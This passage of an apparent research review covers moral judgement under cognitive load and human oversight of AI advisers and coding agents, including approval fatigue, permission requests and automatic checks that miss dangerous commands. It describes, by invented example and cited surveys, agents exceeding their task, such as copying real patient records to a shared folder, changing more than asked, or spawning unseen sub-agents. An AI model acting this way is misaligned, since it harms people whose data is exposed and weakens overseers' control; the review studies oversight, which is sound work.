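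Baron and Gürçay later combined 26 experiments that recorded response times and found that speed did not reliably predict which judgement a person would make. A simpler explanation for slow utilitarian judgements is that people take longer to give an unusual answer. In dilemmas where both answers were equally common, Baron and other colleagues found no difference in speed.

### Later experiments on load

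Attempts to replicate the effect have had mixed results. As part of a project to check well-known findings in experimental philosophy, Cova and colleagues (2018) repeated the digit-search experiment with 85 people and found no significant effect.

*Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) reports a much larger study of about 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Everyone judged four dilemmas, including the lever and the footbridge. About 1,100 of them answered either under time pressure or after a compulsory delay, and the other 311 answered with or without a demanding mental task. Neither time pressure nor load changed their judgements.

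Other experiments did find a shift. Conway and Gawronski (2013) had 57 people judge dilemmas while some of them remembered a string of characters. Those under load made fewer utilitarian judgements, a fairly large difference of 0.73 standard deviations.

Conway and Gawronski also wanted to know which of the two processes load had affected. A person who rejects more sacrifices might care less about consequences or feel a stronger aversion to harm, and answers to an ordinary dilemma don't show which. They therefore added dilemmas in which the harm does more damage than it prevents. *Bright mind, moral mind?* (Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of torturing someone to stop them vandalising a bus stop, rather than to stop a bomb.

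The method assumes that concern for consequences decides the answer with probability U. When it doesn't, aversion to harm leads the person to reject the action with probability D. If the harm isn't worth it, either process leads to rejection, so the chance of rejection is U + (1 − U)D. If the harm is worth it, only aversion does, so the chance is (1 − U)D. Subtracting one from the other gives:

U = rejection rate when the harm isn't worth it − rejection rate when it is

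D = rejection rate when the harm is worth it ÷ (1 − U)

Suppose someone rejects 90% of the pointless harms and 50% of the worthwhile ones. U is then 0.4 and D is about 0.83. If load raises the rejection rate for worthwhile harms to 70% and leaves the other rate unchanged, U falls to 0.2 and D rises only slightly, to about 0.88. Load also reduced U in the real experiment, as the dual-process theory predicts.

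Białek and De Neys (2017) found that the effect of mental load may depend on how the question is worded. In their first study, people remembered a pattern of dots while deciding whether they would sacrifice one person to save five. Those with a complicated pattern were less willing than those with a simple one. In the second study, people judged whether the sacrifice was morally acceptable, and those with a complicated pattern were no less likely to approve. If anything, they approved slightly more often.

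Białek and De Neys also measured confidence. People were about 12% less confident when they refused to sacrifice one person to save five than when they refused to sacrifice five to save one. This suggests they noticed the argument for saving the larger number, even though they rejected it. The drop in confidence was about the same under high and low load, so noticing the conflict did not seem to take much mental effort.

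Bago and De Neys (2019) found more evidence that people can reach a utilitarian judgement quickly. Participants answered each dilemma immediately and then again after reflection. According to Quinlan and Cohen, they gave a utilitarian answer both times in about 74% of cases and switched from a deontological to a utilitarian answer in about 11%. So about 87% of the final utilitarian answers were the same as the first answer.

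The effect of load may also depend on how many lives are at stake. In an experiment by Trémolière and Bonnefon (2014), load made people less likely to approve of killing one person to save five, but it did not make them less likely to approve of killing one to save 500. Quinlan and Cohen report that other researchers interpret the same data in almost the opposite way, because the number of lives saved changed people's answers only when they were under load.

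### What the combined evidence shows

Rehren's 2024 meta-analysis is the best single guide to these conflicting results. It combines 109 measured effects from 68 studies in 44 papers, with 14,003 participants. Some studies used mental load or time limits, while others tired participants out beforehand or used instructions or exercises to encourage or discourage careful thought.

The average effect was small, at 0.06 standard deviations in the direction the dual-process theory predicts (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12), and it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). If judgements follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the group with more opportunity to think would give a more utilitarian judgement than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

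Even this small average may be too high. Fewer small studies than expected had results against the theory, which suggests that some went unpublished. Rehren corrected for this in two ways. One estimated the missing results and gave an average of −0.02, not significantly different from zero. The other gave −0.11, a significant effect in the opposite direction, but this method tends to overcorrect.

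One of the few unpublished sources in the meta-analysis is a master's thesis from Greene's own university, *Short-Term Retention, Time Pressure, and Accessibility Tasks* (Houston, 2010). Houston ran four online experiments with nearly 700 people and concluded that the tasks did not interfere with utilitarian judgement.

Defenders of the theory could reply that the average includes unsuitable dilemmas or ineffective methods. Rehren checked several smaller groups of results:

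| Results included | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.06 | 0.00 to 0.12 |
| Only personal dilemmas | 0.03 | −0.06 to 0.13 |
| Only personal dilemmas that divide opinion | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Estimates of U | 0.11 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| Studies with a successful check that the method worked | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.21 |
| Student participants | 0.15 | 0.03 to 0.27 |
| European participants | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.24 |
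| Several methods combined | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.00 |

The theory predicts the clearest effect in personal dilemmas, but the studies did not find this. Studies that combined several methods should have influenced people's thinking most, yet their average effect was slightly opposite to the prediction. Studies that checked their methods support the theory more, though their average effect did not differ significantly from that of the other studies. The theory also doesn't explain why the effect should be larger among students or Europeans. With this many comparisons, a few significant results could easily arise by chance.

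Results varied between studies more than chance would explain. Load may therefore change judgements in some settings, even in opposite directions, while the average effect stays close to zero. Many of the studies were small, and nearly half of the measured effects came from studies that did not check whether their method had worked.

The meta-analysis is also limited to judgements about what people should do. It leaves out studies that asked participants what they would do themselves, including Białek and De Neys's first study, in which load reduced willingness to make the sacrifice. Operators have to act as well as judge, so what they would do is arguably the more relevant question.

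### Newer experiments and criticisms

Zheng, Wang and Tian (2025), in *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, asked 102 students what they would do in versions of the same four dilemmas, using a similar dot task, and found the opposite of Białek and De Neys's result. When participants had to carry out the sacrifice themselves, those under high load chose it 71% of the time, compared with 57% under low load.

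In another version, a friend was about to pull the lever, and participants had to decide whether to intervene. They let the sacrifice go ahead 70% of the time under high load and 75% under low load, but the difference was not statistically significant. Zheng and colleagues think people with time to reflect hesitate to cause harm themselves because they consider their own responsibility for it, and load may interrupt that thought.

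The two versions resemble two ways of supervising machines. An operator who steers a falling drone towards one person causes the harm directly, while an operator on the loop decides whether to stop a drone that is already steering itself towards that person. Under low load, Zheng and colleagues' participants were clearly more willing to let a sacrifice happen than to carry it out, but under high load the difference disappeared. If operators respond the same way, load might matter more for actions they start than for actions they can veto. With only 97 students left in the analysis, the study is weak support for this, especially since the friend was a person and not a machine.

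In a second experiment, the person to be sacrificed, or one of the victims, was a family member. Students under high load chose the greater good in 50% of cases, compared with 34% under low load. But load made no significant difference when they imagined themselves as a military commander or the leader of an expedition. The effect of load may therefore depend partly on the role people imagine themselves in.

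Quinlan and Cohen question whether such answers reveal how people reason. Calling an answer utilitarian assumes that the person reached it by weighing consequences and made no mistake. Someone might pull the lever for another reason, or choose at random.

Mental load could seem to change people's moral views when it has only made some of them answer carelessly. Suppose 80% of people would normally pull the lever, but load makes a fifth of all respondents answer at random. The share who pull it falls to 74%, and people seem to have become less utilitarian. If only 20% would normally push the stranger off the footbridge, the same proportion of random answers raises that share to 26%, and people seem to have become more utilitarian.

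Carelessness of this kind does not explain Białek and De Neys's results. They also asked participants about sacrificing five people to save one, a choice that would be more common if participants were guessing. Participants rarely chose it, and load had no significant effect on how often they did.

### What the dilemmas leave out

This evidence gives employers no good reason to expect busy operators to lean towards one ethical theory, or to train them to correct for such a lean. Load could still worsen their decisions in ways these experiments might not show, because the experiments remove much of the work an operator has to do before reaching a moral judgement.

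In a trolley dilemma, people know that they have a choice to make, what the options are and who will die in each case. Bostyn and colleagues acknowledge that real decisions involve more uncertainty. The drone operator may see only "alternative landing site, confirm?" and have to find out that the site is a schoolyard and whether anyone is in it. Suppose two operators want to put as few people at risk as possible. One has time to open the camera feed, sees a group of children and chooses the road. The other is busy, relies on a map that marks the school as closed and chooses the yard. They have the same moral principles but decide differently because they have different information.

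Researchers often try to prevent load from affecting whether people take in the facts of a dilemma. Białek and De Neys showed people the dots they had to memorise only after they had read the background, and kept the text on the screen while they decided. This is sensible in a test of moral reasoning, since people can't weigh up facts they haven't understood, but the experiment therefore can't show how often a busy person would miss those facts.

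In their first study, Białek and De Neys also excluded 70 of the 261 participants for mistakes in remembering the dots, because these people might have been ignoring the memory task. An operator could likewise protect a difficult decision by ignoring the other seven drones for a while. The decision might be just as good, but one of those drones could get into trouble unnoticed.

In one task in Tinghög and colleagues' study, participants divided money between themselves and a charity, and neither mental load nor time pressure changed how much they gave. The task presented the choice to them directly, whereas Darley and Batson's hurried students had to notice a man in a doorway. This difference may help explain why hurry reduced helping but time pressure did not reduce giving, though the two situations differed in many other ways.

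Load may also make people less willing to think hard. In three studies with 675 people, Bostyn and colleagues found no relationship between intelligence and utilitarian judgement. They suggest that when load affects these judgements, it reduces motivation rather than ability. A less motivated operator might stop looking for facts sooner, but none of these studies measured that.

People's answers to hypothetical dilemmas may not predict what they do. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) told participants that five mice would receive an electric shock in 20 seconds unless they pressed a button to send it to a single mouse instead. Of these participants, 16% left the five mice to be shocked, compared with 34% of those who only read about the situation. Participants' answers to earlier questionnaires about moral dilemmas did not predict their choices with the mice.

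In most of these experiments, there is also no machine recommending an answer, so they cannot show whether load makes people more likely to accept a machine's recommendation. A more useful experiment for operators would hide the relevant facts behind a click and record who looks at them before deciding. Rieger and colleagues used a similar method when they made luggage screeners uncover X-ray images piece by piece. With a moral dilemma, this method could distinguish people who judged the facts differently from people who never saw them.

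## What happens when people share ethical decisions with AI under pressure?

An operator who faces an ethical decision will often see a machine's recommendation on the same screen. Researchers have tested how people respond, mostly in simulations of drone attacks and hospitals. People follow bad advice often enough to cause concern, but little evidence so far suggests that a tighter deadline makes them follow it more.

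### Four seconds to decide whether to attack

Salatino and colleagues had 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels play drone operators who had to decide whether to attack a target. In some trials the right answer was clear because there were either enemies and no civilians at risk, or no enemies. In the *moral* trials, attacking would eliminate enemies but was likely to harm civilians or infrastructure, while holding back could endanger allied troops.

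Participants had 15 seconds to decide in half the trials and 4 seconds in the other half. They made some decisions alone and others with an AI system's recommendation, which appeared after they had reviewed the scenario. They then saw a picture of a good or bad outcome and rated how responsible they felt for the decision, from −100 to 100.

The average responsibility rating fell from 75.2 without AI to 69.1 with it, and from 73.3 with a 15-second limit to 70.8 with a 4-second limit. In the moral trials, the shorter limit lowered it from 73.8 to 70.3. These differences are statistically significant but small. The largest is about 3% of the scale, and people felt largely responsible in every condition. A lower rating under time pressure may also be fair, since someone with four seconds has less chance to decide well.

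People attacked in 96% of the trials that clearly called for an attack, 2% of those that clearly didn't, and 60% of the moral trials. Salatino and colleagues report no effect of AI or time pressure on these rates. They still take the drop in felt responsibility as support for the idea that time pressure may make people rely too much on AI. Their data do not show this, because the paper does not report how often people followed the AI's recommendations.

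The attack rate is a poor substitute for that figure. Suppose someone deciding alone would attack in 60% of the moral trials. If an AI recommends attacking in a random 60% of them and the person always follows its recommendation, the attack rate is still 60%, even though the person no longer decides anything.

Some decisions are also missing because the next trial began automatically when time ran out. Salatino and colleagues do not say how often this happened. Judging from the published statistics, the analysis of attacks included only about 28 of the 36 participants. These gaps matter because a missed decision is one of the most obvious effects of overload.

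*Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint on the same kind of experiment with cadets and officers, comes closer to testing over-reliance because some of the AI's recommendations were obviously wrong. Wrong recommendations made participants more likely to choose the wrong action, but time pressure did not increase this effect. Time pressure alone did not significantly change their moral decisions either. The two papers may share participants, so they may not be independent evidence. Even the longer time limit in Salatino and colleagues' version was only 15 seconds, which may be too short to think carefully about a difficult case.

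An AI's influence is easier to detect in the attack rate when the AI leans one way. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), the same research group had cadets do a similar task without AI, with an aggressive AI, and with a conservative one. The AI's input influenced the cadets' choices in the moral trials, and they felt less responsible with either AI than without one.

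The group also measured *sense of agency*, the feeling of causing something through one's own actions. Researchers can measure it indirectly, for example by asking how much time seems to pass between an action and its result. On the indirect measure, the cadets' sense of agency was stronger in the moral trials. A person may therefore have a strong sense of agency in a grave decision and still rate their responsibility lower because a machine was involved.

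### Following bad advice without a deadline

People can rely heavily on bad advice even when they have plenty of time. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested 135 people in a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants could look at it for as long as they liked before saying which symbol it had carried.

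After participants gave their first answer, a humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. It had already told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. They then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

When the robot disagreed, people changed their identification in 58% of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. In 62% of cases, their decision about firing was the opposite of the one their first answer implied. The robot's advice contained no information, yet the figures imply that people abandoned about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones in response to it. The higher rate for wrong answers suggests that they had some sense of which answers were doubtful.

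People who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had been more confident in it initially, rating their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who changed their answer.

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues asked participants to decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labelled the objects on the screen. In simple scenes, where participants felt confident in what they saw, the labels did not significantly change their choices. That confidence may help explain the result. A label such as "vehicle" is also weaker than an explicit opinion on what to do.

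If people defer mainly when they are unsure, overload could make them defer more even if haste itself has no effect. An operator with eight drones who has not had time to open a camera feed has little reason to be confident in their own answer. Salatino and colleagues' experiment would not fully capture this, because each scenario gave participants the relevant facts.

Holbrook and colleagues' task had a right answer, so changing a correct one was a mistake, but in a moral dilemma someone may have good reason to change their mind after hearing advice. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had spent three months on a course working with an adviser, which was a robot for 41 of them and a person for 21. The cadets then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in a war.

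After the cadets made their first choice, a robot or human adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians to save soldiers. Thirty cadets changed their answer, in almost equal shares with the robot (49%) and the human (48%). The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. Sixteen returned to their original choice.

No group answered a second time without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds just because they had to answer again. Still, the similar results suggest that people do not give a machine's moral advice special weight. The risk in a fleet is that the same software may advise on every case, so eight drones would tend to repeat one mistake where eight human advisers would probably make different ones.

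### Three ways to share out hospital beds

The pandemic experiment by Van den Bosch and colleagues, in which people had to place 16 patients in too few hospital beds, was one of several at the Dutch research organisation TNO. They compared three ways for a person and an AI agent to share the work:

- *Advice*: the agent recommends where to send each patient, and the person decides.
- *Division*: the agent places the straightforward patients and passes difficult ones to the person, who can change the division.
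- *Delegation*: the agent places every patient, using values the person stated beforehand, and the person watches but cannot intervene.

In November 2020, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues tried these arrangements with seven health professionals (*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, 2021). The professionals first worked alone, then worked with the agent while thinking aloud, and discussed the experience in interviews.

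The seven professionals felt most in control with advice, and five of them ranked it first. When the agent disagreed with them, many took this as a sign that they should change their decision. One explained that "all those other doctors probably know best". But the advice came from ten non-experts, who knew less than the professionals and had judged the patients without any limit on the number of beds.

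A student thesis, *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents* (2021), suggests how this could do harm. Participants did a similar triage task with unexplained advice from either a biased or an unbiased agent. Those with the biased agent did not detect the bias or correct for it.

When patients were divided between the professionals and the agent, the professionals had fewer patients to place but had more to keep track of. Five found it hard to keep an overview. Each intensive care bed the agent filled left one fewer for their own patients, so they felt they had to monitor its decisions as well as make their own. Two others trusted the agent to handle its share and felt less pressure.

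All the professionals were uncomfortable delegating decisions to the agent. They did not feel responsible for its decisions, even though it was using values they had given it. They could ask for explanations, but the agent worked so quickly that one said, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients."

In all three arrangements, the professionals mostly ignored the explanations during the task but called them useful afterwards. This is a problem for designers who rely on explanations to prevent automation bias, since people who already trust the agent have little reason to read them. With only seven participants and a fixed order of arrangements, these interviews are more useful for finding problems than for estimating how common they are.

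In Van den Bosch and colleagues' later experiment with people who had no medical training, 54% of decisions followed the ethical guidelines. Compliance was highest with division, followed by advice. Delegation did not significantly improve compliance compared with working alone.

Participants all worked alone first, so practice may explain some of the advantage that advice and division had over working alone. They did the three shared arrangements in random order, so comparisons among those are more reliable. Delegation also looks worse considering that the solo round came first, because the agent did not clearly beat people who were new to the task.

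Participants reported a lower *moral load* with delegation than in any other arrangement, based on statements such as having made choices they would be reluctant to make in real life. They also liked delegation least. Delegation relieved people of difficult decisions without making those decisions better, so an employer who saw only the moral load ratings might wrongly think it had solved the problem.

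More simulated patients survived when an AI advised people or divided the work with them than when people worked alone. Van den Bosch and colleagues invented the model of patients' health for the experiment and do not claim that it is medically valid.

#### Why stated values were a poor guide

Delegation depends on people being able to tell the agent what they value. In this experiment, the agent gave each patient one to three points for the severity of their symptoms. It then added or subtracted up to one point for fitness, age, sex, profession and family situation. Patients with at least three points went to intensive care if there was a bed, those with at least two went to an ordinary ward, and the rest went home.

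Suppose a participant had said that older people, women, married people and health workers should have priority. An unmarried 28-year-old male librarian with moderate symptoms and low fitness would start with 2 points and lose 0.8. With a score of 1.2, he would be sent home.

Van den Bosch and colleagues found no relationship between the values people stated and the decisions they made. They attribute this to the questionnaire, which asked bluntly whether, for example, men were more or less eligible than women for an intensive care bed. Their scoring method may also be at fault. Even when participants delegated decisions to an agent that used their stated values in its calculations, the decisions did not match those values. One likely reason is that severity counted for much more than the social factors.

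The experiment therefore cannot establish whether people had moral control over the agent, but it does show that it is hard to set ethical rules in advance by asking people what they value. An agent could follow their answers exactly and still make decisions they would reject if they saw the patient.

### When the agent picks out the ethical cases

*Escalation*, or passing difficult decisions to a person, works only if the agent recognises which decisions are difficult. *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) tested this with 72 people who supervised a simulated firefighting robot as it searched a burning office building. The decisions included whether to send firefighters in to rescue a badly injured person.

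The robot predicted how morally sensitive each decision was on a scale from 0 to 6, using formulas based on a survey of 54 people. For a rescue, the formula was:

sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.05R − 1.91T − 0.48D

- R is the number of minutes before the building may collapse.
- T is 1 if the temperature is below the safety threshold and 0 if it is above.
- D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 if not.

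Each participant worked with two versions of the robot, one after the other. The more cautious version handed the participant any decision with a sensitivity above 3.5, and the more autonomous version only those above 5. If the building is dangerously hot, the victim is far from the source of the fire and there are 40 minutes left, the sensitivity is 4.47, so the cautious version asks the participant and the autonomous one decides. With 20 minutes left, the sensitivity rises to 5.47 and both versions ask.

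The formula therefore makes the robot more likely to ask for help as time runs out. This is reasonable if the aim is to identify serious decisions, but it gives the person the hardest ones when there is least time to think. With several robots in the same building, the requests could also arrive at the same time.

The cautious robot escalated 71% of decisions and the autonomous one 19%. Participants could override either robot by taking a decision back or handing one over. In the survey, people became uncomfortable with a machine deciding once the decision's sensitivity reached about 4.2. By that standard, participants should have taken back the autonomous robot's decisions with a sensitivity between 4.2 and 5, but they took back only 27% of them.

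Only 53% of participants noticed that one robot left most decisions to them while the other made about four-fifths of the decisions itself. An operator might therefore not notice if a software update made an agent escalate less often.

Participants rated the cautious robot as more ethical than the autonomous one, averaging 5.8 out of 7 compared with 5.4, but not as significantly more competent. Of the 38 people who noticed the difference, 22 preferred the cautious robot, 11 preferred the autonomous one and five had no preference. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer to be more involved, but the 22 who preferred the cautious robot are less than a third of all participants.

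#### What explanations changed

The robots gave a third of the participants no extra information, showed another third how much each factor had contributed to the predicted sensitivity, and showed the rest the possible good and bad consequences of each option. People who saw the consequences took back more decisions, especially from the autonomous robot when the sensitivity was above 4.1. Reading that firefighters may be trapped gives someone a clearer reason to step in than reading that temperature raised a score.

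This did not significantly raise Verhagen and colleagues' overall score for meaningful human control. The score was the lowest of five measures, each out of 100: how much control people felt, how well they followed the situation, how well they understood the robot, how appropriately they intervened and how responsible they felt. The average was 51 with the cautious robot and 47 with the autonomous one, a small but statistically significant difference.

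When the robots explained consequences, poor intervention less often held the score down, but a weak feeling of control did so more often. One likely reason is that people who took on more decisions had more to do. The same thing happened with the cautious robot, which left more decisions to them.

Participants supervised only one robot, so they could handle the extra work. If an operator supervised eight, the cautious version would send them nearly four times as many decisions as the autonomous one. Some of the benefit of involving the operator might then be lost because decisions would have to wait for an answer.

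### Feeling in control and deciding well

These experiments measured different things, and few of them varied how much pressure people were under:

| Study | Varied the time to decide? | Standard for a good decision | What people reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salatino and colleagues | Yes | None in the moral trials | Responsibility |
| *Split-Second Decisions* | Yes | Rejecting obviously wrong advice | Responsibility |
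| Holbrook and colleagues | No | The symbol shown earlier | Confidence |
| van der Waa and colleagues | No | None | Control and responsibility |
| Van den Bosch and colleagues | No | An expert's reading of guidelines | Control and moral load |
| Verhagen and colleagues | No | A limit based on people's comfort | Control, trust and responsibility |

The triage and firefighting tasks put people under about the same pressure in every condition. They can therefore show which arrangement works better in a busy setting, but not whether people would have decided better with more time.

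People's sense of control was an unreliable guide to the quality of decisions. Van den Bosch and colleagues' participants reported about the same control in every arrangement, even though compliance with the guidelines differed. The health professionals felt much less control under delegation. Professional experience may explain this difference, but so may the questions asked. One item in the later questionnaire asked whether the participant's decisions had led to a good distribution of care. A participant could agree because the agent had distributed care well without them.

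Ratings of felt responsibility are also hard to interpret, because a lower rating might mean that someone has stopped checking the machine or that they have correctly recognised how little influence they had. To tell these apart, researchers would need to compare the rating with what the person did, such as whether they opened the evidence or rejected bad advice. An operator who feels less responsible could still be blamed. *Who is controlling whom?* warns that people who keep the final say may become "moral scapegoats" for an AI system's mistakes.

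All of these experiments paired one person with one adviser or agent at a time. The triage task comes closest to supervising many agents, because many patients competed for attention and for the same beds. Participants followed only one agent's decisions, but most of the professionals struggled to keep track of the overall situation. Several agents drawing on the same beds would probably be harder to follow, and the operator would also have to remember which agents escalate difficult cases and which decide for themselves.

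## What happens to people who supervise AI software agents at work?

Much of the research on people who supervise AI agents at work is about software developers. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 31% of developers used agents in 2025 and 59% in April 2026, though the later survey was smaller. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

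Suppose a developer has three agents working on a clinic's appointment system. One is repairing the calendar, one is writing tests and one is speeding up patient reminders. Every minute or so, one of them stops to ask permission to run a command. Nearly all the commands are harmless, but one would copy real patients' records into a test folder that everyone at the company can open.

The developer is in the loop, so the main danger is a careless yes.

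Developers also have to piece together an agent's progress by reading plans, code and logs, whereas a drone operator can see at a glance where a drone is. Even the finished code doesn't show everything the agent did. Wu and colleagues point out that a command can delete data, and opening a file can expose secrets, without leaving any trace in the code. For example, a developer who checked every line of the reminder program would not find the copied records.

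Agents can also start other agents, so their number can grow without the operator deciding to add any. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. One interviewee said you "can't really perceive" what these sub-agents are doing or what instructions they are following.

Finally, the person who supervises the agents is often the one who wants the job finished. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who must judge whether each step is accurate and safe while pursuing their own goals. Unlike a drone operator, whose job includes stopping drones, a developer delays their own work with every refusal, while a careless approval may harm a patient who has never heard of the agent.

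### Saying yes to nearly everything

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission requests they receive. This rate alone doesn't show whether users review requests carefully, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 3% of requests deserved a refusal.

In a more informative experiment, 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test was about. Only 13.6% refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

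An automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, so most of them were recognisable as dangerous. The testers would have added almost nothing to that check, since they refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands it let through.

Developers may be more careful with their own projects, where they have something to lose. Anthropic also published these results to justify making the automatic check the default setting for many users, and it does not say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random time. If the command came late mainly for people who clicked quickly, the fall from 17% to 5% partly reflects differences between people rather than how many requests they had seen. Still, these objections would have to explain a very large gap. Simon Willison, a software developer, pointed out that the automatic check still misses 11% of the commands, but he agreed that asking people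 to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe.

Many users turn off permission requests altogether. Claude Code has a setting for this, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as unsafe in most situations. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off.

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48% of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully, while 34% said they skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reading requests defeats the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". This is approval fatigue, though impatience seems to play a part as well as tiredness.

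Some requests are also hard to judge even when someone reads them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports and finds that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. The developer at the clinic might see only the script's name and have no way of knowing that it copies patients' records.

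People do not necessarily want fewer decisions, though. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Participants explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's authority. Yet when they could set standing rules in advance, they set most of them to "ask", so they still had to make those decisions when they were busiest.

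Developers who carefully review the code their agents write don't necessarily check the agents' actions as carefully. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. The figure for the other developers was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

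The results also gave no evidence that knowing about the risks alone makes people review agents' requests more closely. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after accounting for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving most types of action without close review more often than other developers did. However, the participants were volunteers describing their own habits, and those who know most about the risks may simply be more honest about those habits.

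### Shortcuts in checking the finished work

In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). The developers set limits beforehand, worked out a plan with the agent and reviewed the result. They rarely watched the agent while it worked.

Developers took shortcuts when they reviewed an agent's work. Many treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, since a plan is much quicker to read than code. They also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer skimmed the list of functions and questioned only those that looked out of place. Developers tended to trust an agent when it used a tool or programming language they didn't know, because they couldn't judge its work. One developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more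 confident when the answers were similar.

The main reason was the amount of material. One developer had tried to criticise every step an agent took and found this "not scalable if I have to move fast". Code someone else wrote is also harder to understand, so even changing a font size could mean a long search. If a developer asked the agent to correct a mistake, it might also change other parts of the code, and the developer had to review everything again.

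Stepping in earlier didn't always save this effort. One developer found that an agent rarely got back on track after a correction, so it was easier to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. This weakens the case for watching agents as they work, because an operator on the loop needs interventions that are both timely and effective.

Dhanorkar and colleagues disagreed at first about the shortcuts. One saw them as risky and another as a way of coping, and they settled on calling them imperfect but necessary. That seems right for ordinary bugs, which often show up later when the program fails. The shortcuts offer less protection for the patients' records. The plan might say "test the reminders on realistic data", and real records would fit that description and pass the tests. The code would look normal, and a second agent might well have done the same, so none of these checks would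 lead the developer to ask whose records they were.

Some developers took fewer shortcuts when more was at stake, at least when they could tell. One read and approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system, because colleagues relied on somebody knowing exactly how it worked. Others let agents work freely on prototypes that nobody would depend on.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which finish quickly and leave little to watch. Agents that run for hours may need more live supervision than these developers gave theirs.

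### Neglect, or attention in the right places?

The Decoder reports usage data, published by Anthropic in February 2026, that allow a more favourable reading of all this. New users of Claude Code let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that beginners have little reason to interrupt because they approve every step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

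Reading only the riskiest-looking commands could be an improvement, as an invented example shows. Suppose a developer's agents run 400 commands a day, of which four are dangerous. A developer who glances at all 400 and catches 15% of the dangerous ones stops 0.6 a day on average. Another developer reads only the 40 that look riskiest, lets the rest through, and catches 90% of the dangerous ones among those 40. If three of the four dangerous commands are in that group, this developer stops 2.7 a day on average. At these catch rates, selective reading stops more dangerous commands as long as more than one in six of them are among the 40.

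Some evidence suggests that people choose what to check closely. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, but only 3% of its requests to take single actions. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% said they were more careful when checking requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve several risky types of action without close review.

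However, the interruption rate doesn't measure whether people step in at the right moments. The rise from 5% to 9% could mean that experienced users have better judgement, but it could also mean that they attempt harder tasks or that agents left alone go wrong more often. Beginners who approve every step can refuse a bad one without interrupting, so counting only interruptions makes them look more passive than they are. The people who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the tool enough to keep using it.

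Wu and colleagues looked for signs that developers who gave agents more freedom compensated with closer review or more safeguards. They compared freedom in 11 kinds of work with approval habits for seven types of action. In 48 of the 77 combinations, more freedom was associated with more approvals without close review. It was not associated with greater use of safeguards in any of the comparisons they made. The survey found no evidence that experienced users direct their attention better, though they may do so.

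The reasons people gave for stepping in are even more relevant to ethical decisions. In the same survey, 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task, 54% because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command, perhaps because such commands are less common. But users also have good reason to notice when an agent misunderstands the task, because they get a worse product. The agent that copies patients' records has understood the task, so its user has less reason to notice the problem.

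Selective supervision is therefore a reasonable strategy for problems that look risky or get in the user's way, but it protects much less against harm that looks routine and falls on someone else.

### What workers say about "brain fry"

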